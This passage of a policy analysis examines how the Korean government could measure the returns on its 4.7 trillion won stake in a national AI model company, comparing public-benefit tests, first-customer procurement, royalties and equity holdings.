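Many supporters of the project would say the state should not judge it as a venture fund would. Governments do not expect a profit from roads, for example. On this view, a company worth only 5 trillion won could still be a success if it made other Korean companies more productive and reduced the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

This is a good argument, and probably the main reason to do the project. But it is easy to abuse, because officials can always find some public benefit after a financial loss. If the ministry wants to count benefits outside the company, it should specify which ones before it invests.

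김 reports that Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI company 42Maru, wants the government to judge its AI budget by the number of companies that have grown through AI and the real economic value they have created, rather than by the amount it spent. The number of companies is easy to count but could mislead, because a company that grew by using a Korean model might have grown just as much with a Chinese one.

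The government could test the Frontier model's benefits by offering subsidised access to 1,000 small companies chosen by lottery from 2,000 applicants, then comparing the two groups' sales and costs after a year. The other applicants could still use any other model, so the comparison would measure what the Korean one adds. The trial would cost very little next to 4.7 trillion won, but it would miss benefits that take longer than a year or spread to companies outside it.

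Protection against foreign dependence is harder to measure, because it matters only if something goes wrong. One could value it like insurance. If there were a 2% chance each year that Korea lost access to foreign models, and having its own would then save the economy 10 trillion won, the protection would be worth 200 billion won a year. Nobody knows the actual probability or saving, and the saving might be smaller than it first appears, since Korean companies could keep running any open Chinese model they had already downloaded. They would mainly lose access to later versions and to closed models.

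The insurance also has value only if the Korean model is good enough to replace foreign ones and the company keeps it up to date. Regularly testing whether important public services could switch to the model, and how much worse they would run, would be more informative than estimating the insurance's value in won.

### The state as first customer

Others in industry and universities want the state to help create demand. Ko Byoung-chul, the Keimyung University computer scientist, told 김 that the government must become the first customer of Korean AI companies, many of which have good technology but too few previous contracts to convince buyers. He wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean services and build as few of their own chatbots as possible, because government services could take customers from private companies.

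Public contracts would also give the Frontier company some revenue while it looked for private customers, and complaints from public bodies might help it improve the model. The contracts would raise the value of the state's shares too, though partly with the state's own money. If public bodies spent 300 billion won a year and investors valued the company at ten times its sales, the contracts would add 3 trillion won to its value and 1 trillion to the value of the state's one-third stake. Over seven years, taxpayers would pay 2.1 trillion won for those contracts.

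If public bodies needed the service anyway and paid a fair price, their spending is not a loss, because they would have spent the money with another supplier. If they paid 300 billion won for something a competitor offered for 200 billion, the extra 100 billion would be a hidden subsidy, and the government should subtract it from any profit it reports on the shares.

Korea's trade agreements also limit how far it can favour domestic suppliers in larger public contracts. They make exceptions for national security and for small companies, so the armed forces could probably choose the Korean model. But an ordinary ministry that wanted a chatbot might have to let foreign companies compete.

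Ko's argument is also mainly about startups, and the Frontier company would hardly be one after raising 9.4 trillion won. If every ministry bought directly from it, startups might lose the contracts he wants them to get. Public bodies could instead buy services from startups that pay to use the Frontier model, which would bring revenue to both the startups and the Frontier company.

### Royalties and Korea's other public shareholdings

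Royalties under the grant rules would have limited the public's gain, but the state could have collected them without selling anything. Under the 2021 rules for a large company, the state could collect at most 1.88 trillion won on a grant of 4.7 trillion won. The company would reach that limit after about 9.4 trillion won of sales from the research, even if it never made a profit. A third of the company would be worth the same amount if the company were worth about 5.6 trillion won. Shares are better for the state above that value, and royalties might be better below it, provided the company had enough sales.

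The state could buy shares and also ask for a small royalty on sales until it had recovered part of its money. Private investors would probably accept this only in exchange for a lower price or a larger stake.

Korea already invests public money in AI companies through the National Growth Fund, a 150 trillion won programme of loans and investments that began in December 2025. The public half comes through a fund at the Korea Development Bank (KDB), created by a law the National Assembly passed in August 2025. Asia Business Daily's *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established* reports that the law also raised the limit on government capital in the bank from 30 trillion won to 45 trillion. The government later increased the KDB fund's planned size to 75 trillion won.

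In March 2026 the National Growth Fund helped lead a funding round of about $400 million for Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips, at a valuation of about $2.3 billion. The fund reportedly put in about 250 billion won. It is also one of the public investors that together account for 116 billion won, or 29%, of the initial capital of KOACC, a computing centre company. The detailed terms of these investments do not seem to be public, but it is easier to see how the fund could get its money back than in the Frontier project. Rebellions was preparing for a stock market listing when it raised the money, and KOACC expects to earn rent. The amounts are also far smaller, so the fund can lose one investment and recover the money from others.

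The state cannot fully sell some of its shareholdings. By law, it must keep at least 51% of KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company. The government's September plan for the Future Response Fund put the Frontier money in the same account as a 500 billion won equity investment in KEPCO, as Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026) reported. A planned sovereign wealth fund might also hold its shares for a long time. Asia Business Daily's *Government Accelerates Creation of Korean Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a plan to buy long-term stakes in companies in strategic industries and build up the returns as national wealth. The state could likewise keep its Frontier shares, leaving the public to wait for dividends or accept the AI model itself as its return.

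The 2027 research budget, by contrast, includes 4.5 trillion won for regional research, and part of that programme will use equity so that the government can recover its money and reinvest it (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*). The science ministry has given few details, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5 trillion is equity or which companies can apply. Stakes in small regional companies may be even harder to sell than a stake in a famous AI developer. But a scheme that depends on reinvesting its money needs rules for getting it back, and the ministry could put similar rules into the Frontier contract.
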